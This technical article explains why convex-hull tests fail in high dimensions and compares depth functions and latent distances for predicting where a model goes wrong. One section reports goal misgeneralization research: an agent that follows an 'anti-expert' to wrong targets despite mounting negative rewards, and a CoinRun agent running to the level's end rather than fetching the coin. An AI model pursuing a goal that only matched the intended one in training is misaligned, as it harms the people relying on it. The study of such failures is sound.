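# Measures of being inside the training data that stay informative in high dimensions

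## What it means to be inside the training data

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples, called the training data, and then applies to new inputs. People who build and use these models generally expect them to work on inputs that resemble the training data and to become unreliable on others. They usually call the inputs a model can handle "inside the training data." To act on this expectation, for example by calling in a human whenever an input falls outside, they need a measure that a program can compute.

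The oldest candidate is a geometric test of whether a new input falls inside the tightest convex boundary around the training examples. In images, text and other data with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, new inputs almost always fall outside it, whether the model handles them well or badly. Other measures of centrality and distance may still vary among these inputs, but it is not yet clear which of them, if any, show where a model's behaviour will go wrong.

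### From a line to a convex hull

With one input variable, a point is inside the training data if it lies between the smallest and largest observations. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2009) gives an example with observations at x = 0, 1 and 3. If a curve is fitted to them, a prediction at x = 2 is interpolation and a prediction at x = 200 is extrapolation. The fitted formula returns a number for any x, so its output doesn't show which kind of prediction it is. King and Zeng's earlier paper, *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), uses a straight line relating income to schooling. If one more year of education goes with an extra 1,000 dollars of income a year, the line also predicts an extra 50,000 dollars a year for fifty more years of education.

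Outside the range of the data, the observations no longer help us choose between models. King and Zeng plot a straight line and a quadratic curve that fit the same observations about equally well and are indistinguishable within the data. Farther out, the quadratic leaves even the widening confidence interval around the line, because the interval is calculated on the assumption that the straight line is correct.

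The convex hull carries "between the smallest and the largest" over to many variables. It is the smallest convex set that contains the training points, or equivalently the set of all their weighted averages. A point x lies in the hull of x₁, …, x_N if there are weights λ₁, …, λ_N, none negative and summing to 1, such that

x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λ_N x_N.

In two dimensions the hull is a polygon, and in three it is the shape shrink-wrap would take around the points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as falling inside the hull or on its boundary, and extrapolation as falling outside it. Ruis illustrates the definition in a blog post of the same title, with four training points at (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2), the corners of a square. The point (1.5, 1.5) is in the hull, with a weight of one quarter on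 each corner. The point (2.5, 2) is outside it, because every corner's first coordinate is 1 or 2 and no weighted average of those is 2.5.

Machine-learning papers also use "interpolation" to mean that a model fits its training data with zero error. That sense doesn't specify where a new input lies relative to the training data. Here the word always has the geometric sense.

People had understandable reasons to hope that the hull marked the region where they could trust a model. The hull requires no assumption about the kind of model, and a computer can check whether a point is inside by searching for the weights, without constructing the hull. On small problems it also agrees with common sense. King and Zeng applied it to a dataset of countries with a handful of variables each. The hypothetical case of Poland turning autocratic in 1990 fell inside the hull because the data included autocracies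 much like Poland, while Canada turning autocratic in 1996 fell outside. More recently, *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* (2022) proposed that models used in medicine and elsewhere should flag inputs outside the hull, so that a physician would know when to be wary.

An early doubt about the convex hull was that a point inside it can still be far from any data, if the data lie near the hull's edge and leave the middle empty. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) also notes that the hull can contain sparse regions, but holds that predictions outside the hull are harder in most practical cases.

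Nicholas Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides raised a second objection in 2008: the hull was too severe a standard, because with many variables and few observations most points fall outside it. King and Zeng replied that the space really is that empty, since dividing each of ten variables into ten bands creates ten billion cells to fill. They were right about the emptiness, but a test that gives the same result for nearly every input doesn't help decide which inputs to distrust. Balestriero and colleagues argue that this always happens above about 100 dimensions.

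### Depth, distance and latent space

The hull gives a yes or a no. The alternatives give a number, and Ruis's square is enough to show how differently they behave.

A depth function scores how central a point is in a distribution: the score is highest in the middle and falls outwards. The best-known example is half-space depth, also called Tukey depth after the statistician John Tukey, who introduced it in 1975. Cut the space in two with a flat boundary through x, count the share of training points on one side (including any on the boundary itself), and turn the cut until that share is as small as possible:

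depth(x) = the minimum, over all directions u, of the share of training points y with u · (y − x) ≥ 0.

Any line through the centre of the square leaves at least two of the four corners on each side, so the centre has depth 1/2. Everywhere else in the square, some line through the point cuts off a single corner, so the depth is 1/4. Outside the square it is 0. *Private Center Points and Learning of Halfspaces* (2019) gives an equivalent definition in which the depth of x, counted in points, is the smallest number of training points whose removal leaves x outside the hull of the rest. When computed from a finite sample, half-space depth can therefore vary inside the hull but is zero everywhere outside it, however near or far the input is.

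Mahalanobis distance keeps growing outside. It is the distance from the mean in units of the data's own spread in each direction,

d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ),

where μ is the mean of the data and Σ their covariance matrix, the table of how much each variable varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Take data that spread out ten times as far from left to right as from top to bottom, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 and no correlation. A point 5 units to the right of the mean is then at distance 0.5, which is unremarkable. A point 5 units above the mean is at distance 5, which is extreme.

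Nearest-neighbour distance does without a mean. It is the distance from x to the k-th closest training point,

r_k(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖,

where x₍ₖ₎ is that training point and k is a number that the user picks. For the two points in Ruis's example the measures come out as follows, with the covariance computed by dividing by the number of points.

| Measure | (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| In the convex hull | yes | no |
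| Half-space depth | 1/2 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 2.24 |
| Distance to nearest training point | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Distance to second-nearest training point | 0.71 | 1.12 |

The centre of the square is as "inside" as a point can be by the hull, by depth and by Mahalanobis distance, yet it is farther from its nearest training point than the outside point is. Moving from k = 1 to k = 2 reverses that ranking. So these are not interchangeable estimates of one underlying quantity, and a result about one of them does not carry over to the next. (Another family of measures asks how probable an input is, which leads to the idea of a typical set and to surprises of its own.)

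All of this presupposes a space to measure in. The raw input is often a poor choice, since moving a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change almost every number in it and nothing that matters. Researchers therefore usually measure in a latent space, the space of a network's internal activations, most often those of its last hidden layer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe a classifier as two functions in sequence,

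prediction = c(e(x)),

where e turns the input into a list of numbers, its latent representation, and c turns that list into a choice of class. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the list has 512 entries.

A latent distance is any of the scores above computed on e(x) instead of x. Mahalanobis distance is usually computed to the mean of each class, and the smallest of these distances is the score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scales every latent vector to length 1 and uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes.

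The network learns e for its own task, so e may leave out features that would set a new input apart from the training data. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs might have only two latent numbers, with training cats near (1, 0) and training dogs near (0, 1). If an airplane shares the features the network uses to tell cats from dogs, it might land at (0.9, 0.1), a distance of 0.14 from the typical cat. Li and colleagues use the same animals to make the general point that training didn't require the network to represent what makes an airplane unlike both.

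### Three tests of a measure

A measure of being inside the training data can be tested in three ways, and it matters a lot which one a paper uses.

- The variation test: does the measure take usefully different values on different new inputs?
- The detection test: does it separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, meaning inputs from a different distribution than the training data? The literature calls the latter out-of-distribution, or OOD, inputs.
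- The prediction test: does it pick out the inputs on which the model will behave badly?

Researchers mostly score detection and prediction with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) explain in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that it equals the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If two unfamiliar inputs score 2 and 4 and two familiar ones score 1 and 3, the unfamiliar input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Much of the measure's appeal is that it requires no choice of threshold, but it also ignores how rare the positive cases are. If one input in ten thousand is dangerous, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still raise hundreds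 of false alarms for each true one.

"Positive" can mean "unfamiliar" or it can mean "the model gets it wrong", and the two can give very different numbers for the same score. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated them as separate problems from the start. One of their models labelled the parts of speech in text from the *Wall Street Journal*, and their score was simply the probability that the model gave to its top answer. It reached an AUROC of 0.96 at picking out the model's mistakes on newspaper text, and 0.61 at telling words in weblogs from words in the newspaper. (The weblog text was close in style to the newspaper's, which made it hard to detect.)

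A measure that gives every input the same value fails all three tests, since its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the positive cases are. Passing one test guarantees much less. Random numbers vary and detect nothing. Between detection and prediction the gap is less obvious, and Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, locate it exactly. The best possible score for detection is the likelihood ratio

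p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x),

the probability density of x under the unfamiliar distribution divided by its density under the training distribution. The model's predictions appear nowhere in this ratio. Swap the model for a much worse one and the ideal detector stays the same, while the set of mistakes changes completely.

The two tests nearly coincide when the unfamiliar inputs belong to classes that the model has never seen, such as the airplane. Every label the model can give them is wrong, so detecting them amounts to predicting errors. In other cases the two tests differ. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, consider a classifier of apes and bears that is shown an ape of a breed missing from its training data. People can disagree about whether that picture is an outlier, but not about whether the classifier labels it an ape.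 They also note that the standard detection protocol gives a score credit for accepting familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

Most of the literature nevertheless runs the detection test. Jaeger and colleagues found that most papers on OOD detection have the stated purpose of catching a classifier's failures but measure something else. Convenience is probably part of the reason, since labeling inputs as coming from another dataset takes no work. At the time of their survey, research on predicting errors directly had the opposite gap, because it used almost exclusively test data from the training distribution, where unfamiliar inputs rarely arise. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) still describes most work as treating OOD detection and error prediction separately.

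Which model does better can depend on the test. Li, Sha and colleagues trained the same network twice on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, once normally and once with CutMix, a technique that pastes pieces of training images into each other. The CutMix version was better at recognizing handwritten digits as foreign but worse at ranking its answers by reliability. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, conclude from their experiments that very good detection results can give a false impression of safety. For deciding when to trust a model, the test that matters is how well a measure predicts whether the model's answers are reliable, and a good detection score is at most a reason to run that test.

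### Two ways to generalize badly

Bad behaviour in a classifier is a wrong label, but in a system that acts it takes two forms. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in a single agent. The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. In training, it earned a reward for each correct sphere and had a partner, an expert bot that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the bot, usually getting the order right on its first try.

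When the researchers then flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a loss of competence. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles as well as before and followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next, even though it could observe the negative rewards accumulating. The second outcome was much worse, because an agent that stands still or moves at random in this world typically ends with a reward of 0 or 1, while the one that followed the anti-expert went far below zero.

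Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The feedback in training was correct, and the system still has the abilities that the intended goal requires. Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour, so a system has a goal if its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that task. In the best-known case, designers wanted an agent in the video game CoinRun to fetch a coin, but it learned to run to the end of the level.

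This distinction complicates the prediction test. The upside-down view changes everything the agent sees, so almost any measure of distance from the training data should detect it. With the anti-expert, the spheres, the obstacles and the partner look as they did in training, and only the partner's route and the resulting rewards are new. A distance score would therefore probably be higher for the upside-down view, which is harmless, than for the anti-expert, which is harmful. This is inferred from the set-up rather than measured, but it is reason enough to run the prediction test separately for lost competence and for wrong goals.

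## Mathematical results on convex hulls

A short proof shows why the convex hull fails the variation test in high dimensions. It uses a single half-space, which is a flat boundary and everything on one side of it.

### A bound from one half-space

Draw N training points independently from some distribution, and let x be a fixed new input. Pick any half-space H that contains x, and let q be the share of the distribution that lies in H. If x is in the hull, then at least one training point lies in H. Otherwise every training point would be strictly on the other side of the boundary, and so would every weighted average of them, including x. Each training point lands in H with probability q, so the chance that at least one of the N does is at most Nq:

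P(x is in the hull of N points) ≤ Nq.

The bound is tightest for the half-space with the smallest share of the distribution. For that half-space, q is the half-space depth of x, computed from the whole distribution instead of a sample.

Take a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. It looks the same from every direction, so the depth of x depends only on its distance from the centre. Giannopoulos and Tziotziou (2025), in *Moments of the Cramér transform of log-concave probability measures*, give it as

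q(x) = 1 − Φ(‖x‖),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Most points lie at a distance of about √d. At that radius, q is about 2×10⁻⁸ for d = 30, so with a million training points x has at most a 2% chance of being in the hull. For d = 100, q is about 8×10⁻²⁴, and even a trillion training points leave a chance below one in a hundred billion.

Some new inputs fall closer to the centre and have better odds. To allow for them, Brazitikos and Chasapis (2024), in *Sharp estimates for the Cramér transform of log-concave measures and geometric applications*, use a lemma that goes back to Martin Dyer, Zoltán Füredi and Colin McDiarmid. For any region A,

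expected share of the distribution in the hull ≤ (share in A) + N × (greatest depth outside A).

In the 100-dimensional Gaussian, let A be the ball of radius 8 around the centre. A contains about 0.2% of the distribution, and the depth outside A is at most 6×10⁻¹⁶. The hull of a trillion training points therefore contains, on average, less than 0.3% of new inputs from the same distribution. For such data, being outside the hull does not indicate that an input is unfamiliar.

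### How many points would fill the hull

How large would N have to be for the hull to hold most of the distribution? When the coordinates are independent, the answer comes from a standard estimate called the Chernoff bound, which gives q(x) ≤ exp(−Λ*(x)). Here Λ* is the Cramér transform of the distribution,

Λ*(x) = the maximum, over all vectors ξ, of ξ · x − ln E[exp(ξ · X)],

with X a random point from the distribution. For independent coordinates Λ*(x) is a sum of d one-dimensional terms, and by the law of large numbers it is close to d times the average term for nearly every x. For the cube, meaning points spread evenly over [−1, 1] in each coordinate, the average term is ln(2π) − γ − ½ ≈ 0.76, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Nearly every point of the cube thus has a depth of at most about exp(−0.76d), and the hull stays nearly empty until N gets close to exp(0.76d).

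Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid proved in 1992 that slightly more points than this are also enough. Suppose every point of A has depth at least q. If the hull misses part of A, then one of its faces, spanned by d training points, has a half-space beyond it that holds a share of at least q and that the other N − d training points all missed. The chance of this is at most

2 · C(N, d) · (1 − q)^(N−d),

where C(N, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the N points. It becomes negligible once N exceeds d/q by a logarithmic factor. Depth therefore controls the hull from both sides.

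The table gives the leading term of the threshold for three distributions. As d grows, the covered share tends to 0 if the exponent is a fixed percentage below the listed value, and to 1 if it is a fixed percentage above.

| Distribution | Points needed | d = 30 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | exp(0.5d) | 3×10⁶ | 5×10²¹ |
| Cube | exp(0.76d) | 8×10⁹ | 10³³ |
| Ball | exp(½ d ln d) | 10²² | 10¹⁰⁰ |

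These are limits as d grows, so at d = 30 the true figures could differ by a few orders of magnitude. For the ball, *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis, 2022) gives a finer exponent, (d+1)/2 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d/2)) for even d, with an error of order √d. Raising e to this exponent at d = 30 gives about 2×10²², close to the simple formula's result.

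The ball needs so many points because nearly all of its volume is close to the surface. In 30 dimensions, half the volume lies beyond 97.7% of the radius. The half-space beyond a point at that distance cuts off a cap with about 10⁻²² of the volume. More generally, a cap that starts at distance r from the centre of a ball of radius 1 holds roughly (1 − r²)^(d/2) of the volume. For a typical point, 1 − r² is of order 1/d, so q is about d^(−d/2), or exp(−½ d ln d).

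### Log-concave distributions and the slicing conjecture

A similar result holds for every log-concave distribution, meaning one whose density has a concave logarithm. Gaussians belong to this class, and so do uniform distributions on any convex shape. Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis (2022), in *Half-space depth of log-concave probability measures*, proved that the hull covers almost nothing as long as

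N ≤ exp(c·d / L_d²),

where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the distribution or on d. L_d is the largest possible value of the isotropic constant,

L = (peak density)^(1/d) · (det Σ)^(1/(2d)),

which compares how high the density peaks with how widely the distribution spreads. At the time, the best known bound on L_d grew like √(ln d), so the theorem guaranteed only exp(c·d / ln d).

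The remaining step was to prove the slicing conjecture, which Jean Bourgain posed in the 1980s. It states that every convex body of volume 1, in any dimension, has a flat slice whose (d−1)-dimensional volume exceeds some universal constant. This is equivalent to L_d staying bounded as d grows. *Affirmative Resolution of Bourgain's Slicing Problem using Guan's Bound* (Klartag and Lehec, 2024) proved it, and Pierre Bizeul soon found another proof. With L_d bounded, the logarithm in the exponent disappears, so the hull of exp(cd) points covers almost nothing for any log-concave distribution.

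In the other direction, Giannopoulos and Tziotziou showed that the convex hull of exp(C·d ln d) points, for another constant C, always covers almost all of the distribution. The ball requires that order of magnitude, so only the constant in the general guarantee can be improved. Brazitikos and Chasapis conjecture that each log-concave distribution has its own sharp threshold between the two extremes, at the exponential of its average Λ*, and they prove this when the coordinates are independent.

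The general theorem guarantees exponential growth but gives no usable number for a particular dataset at d = 100. Klartag and Lehec describe the explicit bound on L_d obtainable from their proof as "absurdly large", and a large L_d makes the exponent tiny. The theorem also assumes a log-concave density, which has a single peak, so it does not cover data in well-separated clusters. The Nq bound has neither problem, but using it requires finding q.

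With discrete data, the hull of the training points can fill almost all of the space and still exclude almost all of the possible data points. If every data point is a corner of a d-dimensional cube, a new point is in the hull only if it repeats a training point, because no corner is a weighted average of other corners. The covered share is then the fraction of the 2^d corners already drawn, as Brazitikos and Pafis (2026) point out in *Discrete log-concavity and threshold phenomena for atomic measures*. But the hull of random corners fills nearly the whole volume of the cube from about exp(0.19d) points on, by a threshold that Pafis (2023) restates in *Threshold for the expected measure of the convex hull of random points*. In 100 dimensions, that is roughly 240 million corners out of 10³⁰.

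Brazitikos and Pafis also treat the opposite case, where points have whole-number coordinates and lie within a fixed distance of the origin. The number of sample points needed then grows only like a power of d, because there are so few possible points that a sample soon contains most of them.

### The conflicting threshold for the ball

Balestriero and colleagues state a much smaller threshold for the ball. According to their first theorem, the probability that a new point falls in the hull tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if it is below. At d = 30 this threshold is about 1,100 points, compared with 10²² in the table above.

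For a new point at the median radius of the 30-dimensional ball, q is about 10⁻²², so by the Nq bound, 1,100 training points enclose it with a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁹. Even when points nearer the centre are included, 1,100 training points cover less than 0.1% of the whole ball's volume on average, as the lemma shows when A is the inner ball of three quarters the radius.

Balestriero and colleagues cite Bárány and Füredi (1988), *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, for their theorem, but that paper addresses a different question. It concerns the probability that the hull of N random points in the ball has exactly N vertices, meaning that no point lies in the hull of the others. For any fixed ε > 0, this probability tends to 1 when N = 2^(d/2)·d^(−ε) and to 0 when N = 2^(d/2)·d^(3/4+ε). When N is above the second figure, at least one training point almost certainly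 lies inside the hull of the rest, but nearly all the others can still be vertices.

A rough calculation shows where 2^(d/2) comes from. The innermost of N random points lies at a radius r with r^d ≈ 1/N, since a ball of that radius holds about one point. A point at radius r begins to have a fair chance of being enclosed when the cap beyond it also holds about one point, so that (1 − r²)^(d/2) ≈ 1/N. Both conditions hold when r² = ½ and N = 2^(d/2). The 1988 threshold is therefore the number of points at which the most central training point, at about 71% of the radius, becomes enclosed, while a typical new point lies much farther out.

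With this mistake, Balestriero and colleagues understate their case, because the hull requires vastly more data than they say. Their simulations don't depend on the theorem, and for Gaussian data they also quote an exact formula by Zakhar Kabluchko and Dmitry Zaporozhets.

### Why the centre is easy to enclose

The centre of a distribution behaves very differently from a typical point. J. G. Wendel proved in 1962 that, if the distribution is symmetric about its centre and puts no mass on any hyperplane through it,

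P(the centre is in the hull of N points) = P(at least d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin).

When N = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and the probability of at least d heads is exactly 1/2. In 100 dimensions, the centre therefore has a 50% chance of being inside the convex hull of 200 points, and about a 99.9% chance with 250 points.

The proof relies on symmetry. A training point and its mirror image through the centre are equally likely, so we can fix N lines through the centre and toss a coin to choose an end of each. The centre is outside the hull exactly when all the chosen ends lie on one side of some hyperplane through it. For lines in general position, the number of such choices out of 2^N is

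2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

whichever way the lines point. Dividing by 2^N gives the probability of fewer than d heads.

This is consistent with the Nq bound, which rules out nothing at the centre, where the depth is ½. The average of all training photographs is always in the hull but is usually a grey blur that resembles none of them.

### Affine dimension and the number of factors

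In these results, d is the affine dimension of the data, which is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the training points, not the number of stored coordinates. Weighted averages of the training points never leave that subspace. If every image in a collection has the same black border, a new image from that collection has it too, so the border pixels do not affect whether the new image is in the hull. Balestriero and colleagues checked this by keeping Gaussian data in a four-dimensional flat subspace while they increased the dimension of the space around it. The number of points needed for a given chance of a new point falling inside the hull did not change.

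The number of factors that generate the data can be much smaller than d, but it can't replace d, because averages follow straight lines and the data may curve. If the data lie on a straight line, a new point falls between the smallest and largest of N training points with probability (N−1)/(N+1). If the data lie on a circle, one number, the angle, still determines each point. But no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it, so every new point is outside the hull, however large N is.

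Balestriero and colleagues simulated a one-factor curve that winds through more and more dimensions. They describe it as a walk around a simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. The number of training points needed for their convex hull to contain new points rose with the affine dimension, although the curve still had only one factor. They describe the growth as exponential, but this can't be a general rule for curves, because no number of points is enough for a circle and some other curves need surprisingly few.

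Images of a bright dot, one pixel wide, sliding along a row of 101 pixels have affine dimension 100. Between two pixels, the dot divides its brightness between them, so the image moves along a straight edge from one corner of a simplex to the next. A new image is in the hull exactly when there are training images on both sides of it within the same gap between pixels, and a little under 400 random training images give even odds of this. For a point at the typical radius of a Gaussian with the same affine dimension, the Nq bound shows that even odds take more than 6×10²² samples. So having few factors of variation doesn't prevent high affine dimension, but the number of samples needed also depends on the shape of the data.

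Affine dimension also doesn't depend on how much the data vary in each direction. Stretching or squeezing the space moves the training points, the new input and the hull together, so it doesn't change whether the input is inside the hull. A new input from a Gaussian with a spread of 1 in four directions and one millionth in 96 others has exactly the same probability of falling inside the hull as one from a round Gaussian in 100 dimensions. Noise too faint to see can therefore put nearly every new input outside the hull.

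## Mathematical results on depth functions

Like a convex hull test, half-space depth computed from a sample cannot rank the inputs outside the hull, because they all have a depth of zero. If there are more dimensions than training points, the hull has no volume, so the sample depth is zero almost everywhere, as Dutta, Ghosh and Chaudhuri point out in *Some intriguing properties of Tukey's half-space depth* (2011).

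### Half-space and simplicial depth

With N training points, the smallest positive value that half-space depth can take is 1/N. More data therefore help only if the true depth, meaning the depth computed from the whole distribution, is not much smaller than that. For a new input X from a standard Gaussian, the true depth, 1 − Φ(‖X‖), is the probability that an independent standard normal variable Z exceeds ‖X‖. Averaging over X gives

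average depth = P(Z > ‖X‖) = P(t_d > √d),

where t_d follows Student's t-distribution with d degrees of freedom. This is roughly 2^(−d/2)/√(πd), or 3×10⁻⁶ for d = 30 and 5×10⁻¹⁷ for d = 100.

Even these figures overstate how well half-space depth works, because a few unusually central inputs dominate the average. In 100 dimensions, an input at the typical radius of 10 has a depth of about 8×10⁻²⁴, several million times smaller than the average. Most of the average comes from inputs around radius 7, although fewer than one input in 100,000 falls that close to the centre.

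The exponential decline extends beyond Gaussians. Brazitikos and colleagues proved that the average half-space depth of any log-concave distribution lies between exp(−c₁d) and exp(−c₂d/L²), where L is the distribution's isotropic constant and c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive numbers. *A note on slicing* (Klartag and Lehec, 2026) gives a short proof that L ≤ √(5/π) ≈ 1.26 for uniform distributions on convex bodies. L therefore can't weaken the upper bound much for these distributions, but c₂ still has no stated value.

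Simplicial depth, which Regina Liu introduced in 1990, is the probability that d + 1 random points from the distribution form a simplex containing x. Liu observed that it is at most 2^(−d) for any distribution that has a density and is angularly symmetric, meaning that opposite directions from the centre are equally likely. This bound is Wendel's coin-tossing formula with N = d + 1, where all d tosses must come up heads. So in 100 dimensions even the centre has a simplicial depth of only 8×10⁻³¹, whereas its half-space depth is ½. Chakraborty and Chaudhuri (2014) cite Liu's result as their reason for examining other depth functions in *On data depth in infinite dimensional spaces*.

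### Theorems in infinitely many dimensions

Statisticians often treat very high-dimensional data, such as temperature curves or measurements of thousands of genes, as if each data point had infinitely many coordinates. Dutta and colleagues proved that half-space depth can then be zero at almost every point, even when it is computed from the whole distribution. Their theorem assumes that

- the coordinates X₁, X₂, … are independent, with mean 0 and variances σ₁², σ₂², … that have a finite sum;
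- the fourth moments are finite, and the sum of E[Xᵢ⁴]/(i²σᵢ⁴) over all i is finite too.

Independent Gaussian coordinates with a finite total variance satisfy both conditions. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which a variable with variance V exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most V/t². Applying this to the projection of the data onto a direction u, and then choosing the best u, gives

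half-space depth of x ≤ 1 / (x₁²/σ₁² + x₂²/σ₂² + …).

The sum on the right is the squared Mahalanobis distance of x. For a random point, each term averages 1, and the fourth-moment condition ensures that the infinite sum diverges. The same inequality holds in d dimensions, where the squared Mahalanobis distance averages d. At points where it is close to d, half-space depth is at most about 1/d, whatever the shape of the distribution.

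Chakraborty and Chaudhuri extended the theorem to dependent coordinates and to projection depth, which compares x with the data in the direction where it stands out most:

projection depth of x = 1 / (1 + the maximum, over all directions u, of |u · x − centre of u · X| / spread of u · X).

Projection depth here uses the mean as the centre and the standard deviation as the spread. Subtracting from each coordinate the prediction of a linear regression on the earlier coordinates leaves a remainder. Half-space and projection depth are both zero almost everywhere if these remainders have positive variance, meet a moment condition, and become close to independent quickly enough as the gap between coordinates grows. Gaussians always meet the last two conditions. Both depths are also zero almost everywhere for random continuous curves with a Gaussian distribution and a positive definite covariance.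 If two classes of such data differ only by a shift, nearly every data point has depth zero with respect to both classes, so neither depth can help tell the classes apart.

Using the median and median absolute deviation, which are less sensitive to outliers than the mean and standard deviation, does not prevent the collapse. In *Projection depth for functional data*, Bočinec, Nagy and Yeon (2025) proved this for every infinite-dimensional Gaussian with a positive definite covariance. Such a distribution has finite total variance, so its spread is arbitrarily small in some directions, and almost every point is an extreme outlier relative to some of them.

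Spatial depth avoids the collapse. It is

spatial depth of x = 1 − ‖E[(x − X)/‖x − X‖]‖,

so each data point contributes one arrow of length 1 towards x, however far away it is. At the centre of a symmetric distribution the arrows cancel and the depth is 1. Far outside the data they all point the same way and the depth approaches 0. Chakraborty and Chaudhuri proved that spatial depth takes every value in (0, 1], and that new points from the distribution have a positive chance of scoring in any interval between 0 and 1. Their theorem requires a finite total variance and no single point with positive probability. It also requires that, for every d, the first d coordinates could still fall in any region of d-dimensional space when all the later coordinates are known. Gaussians with a positive definite covariance qualify.

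They also computed the depths on small samples. One had 50 draws from a 4,000-dimensional Gaussian, and another had the activity of 2,000 genes in 40 colon tumours and 22 samples of normal tissue. Half-space and projection depth were zero for every data point, while spatial depth was well spread out. By spatial depth, every tumour sample was deeper among the tumours than among the normal samples, and 20 of the 22 normal samples were deeper among the normal samples than among the tumours.

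But the simulated Gaussian was a very easy case. The variance of its k-th coordinate was 1/k⁴, so the first coordinate held 92% of the total variance and the data were close to one-dimensional in ordinary distance. The theorem is also limited, because nearly all points can have nearly the same depth even when depth has a positive probability of falling in every interval.

### When the ordering is right and the estimate fails

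For a Gaussian there is nothing wrong with the order in which half-space depth ranks points. If m is the Mahalanobis distance of x, then

- half-space depth = 1 − Φ(m),
- projection depth = 1/(1 + m), with the mean and standard deviation,
- Mahalanobis depth = 1/(1 + m²), which is simply a rescaling of Mahalanobis distance.

All three fall as m grows, so they rank any set of points identically and have the same AUROC on any test. In 100 dimensions, true half-space depth falls from 10⁻¹⁹ at radius 9 to 2×10⁻²⁸ at radius 11. Its logarithm would be a usable score if it could be computed.

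A sample of a million points can't show differences between numbers this small. Mahalanobis distance requires only a mean and a covariance matrix, which Mozharovskyi and Valla (2022), in *Anomaly detection using data depth*, count as d + d(d+1)/2 parameters, or 5,150 for d = 100. A few tens of thousands of training points are plenty to estimate them. But Mahalanobis distance assumes a shape, because its surfaces of equal distance are always ellipsoids, even in regions where there are no data to check this against.

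*On the quality of randomized approximations of Tukey's depth* (Briend, Lugosi and Oliveira, 2023) restates a standard guarantee that, with high probability, the half-space depth computed from n points in d dimensions is within a constant multiple of √(d ln(n)/n) of the true depth at all points simultaneously. This bounds the absolute error, but ranking typical inputs from a 100-dimensional Gaussian would require a small relative error. Nearly all of these inputs have a true depth of at most 10⁻¹⁵, so a program that printed 0 for every input would be accurate to within 10⁻¹⁵ on them.

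For other distributions the ordering itself can be wrong. *Data Depth as a Risk* (Castellanos and Mozharovskyi, 2025) gives an example with two round clusters of equal size, centred at (−3.5, −3.5) and (3.5, 3.5). The midpoint between the clusters has a half-space depth of ½ by symmetry, although it is almost five standard deviations from either centre. Each cluster's own centre has a depth of only about ¼, because a line through it can separate half of that cluster from the rest of the data. More data wouldn't fix this. Mahalanobis distance to the overall mean has the same problem, which is one reason to compute it separately for each class.

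### Dilution of a shift along one axis

Spatial depth is easy to estimate, and a round 100-dimensional Gaussian shows what it can still miss. For a point at distance r from the centre, the average arrow has a length of about r/√(r² + d), so

spatial depth ≈ 1 − r/√(r² + d).

A typical input has r = 10 and a depth of 1 − √(1/2) ≈ 0.29. The distance r varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so depth varies by about 0.025. A thousand training points are enough to estimate a typical input's depth to within about 0.002.

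Shifting an input by five standard deviations along one axis raises r² only from about 100 to about 125 and lowers the depth from 0.29 to 0.25, a drop of about 1.5 times the depth's normal variation. On that axis alone, the shift would be obvious, since a standard normal variable strays that far less than once in a million draws. The depth changes so little because random variation in the other 99 coordinates largely hides the shift.

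Even with unlimited data, no other depth in this section that is independent of the choice of axes could do better on this example. Rotating a round Gaussian about its centre leaves it unchanged, so any such depth gives the same score to all points at the same distance from the centre and can at best rank inputs by that distance. This ranking gives an AUROC of about 0.87 for telling shifted inputs from ordinary ones, and the true half-space, Mahalanobis and spatial depths all reach it. In 10,000 dimensions, the same shift gives an AUROC of about 0.55, close to guessing. A shift has to grow roughly as the fourth root of the dimension d to remain equally detectable.

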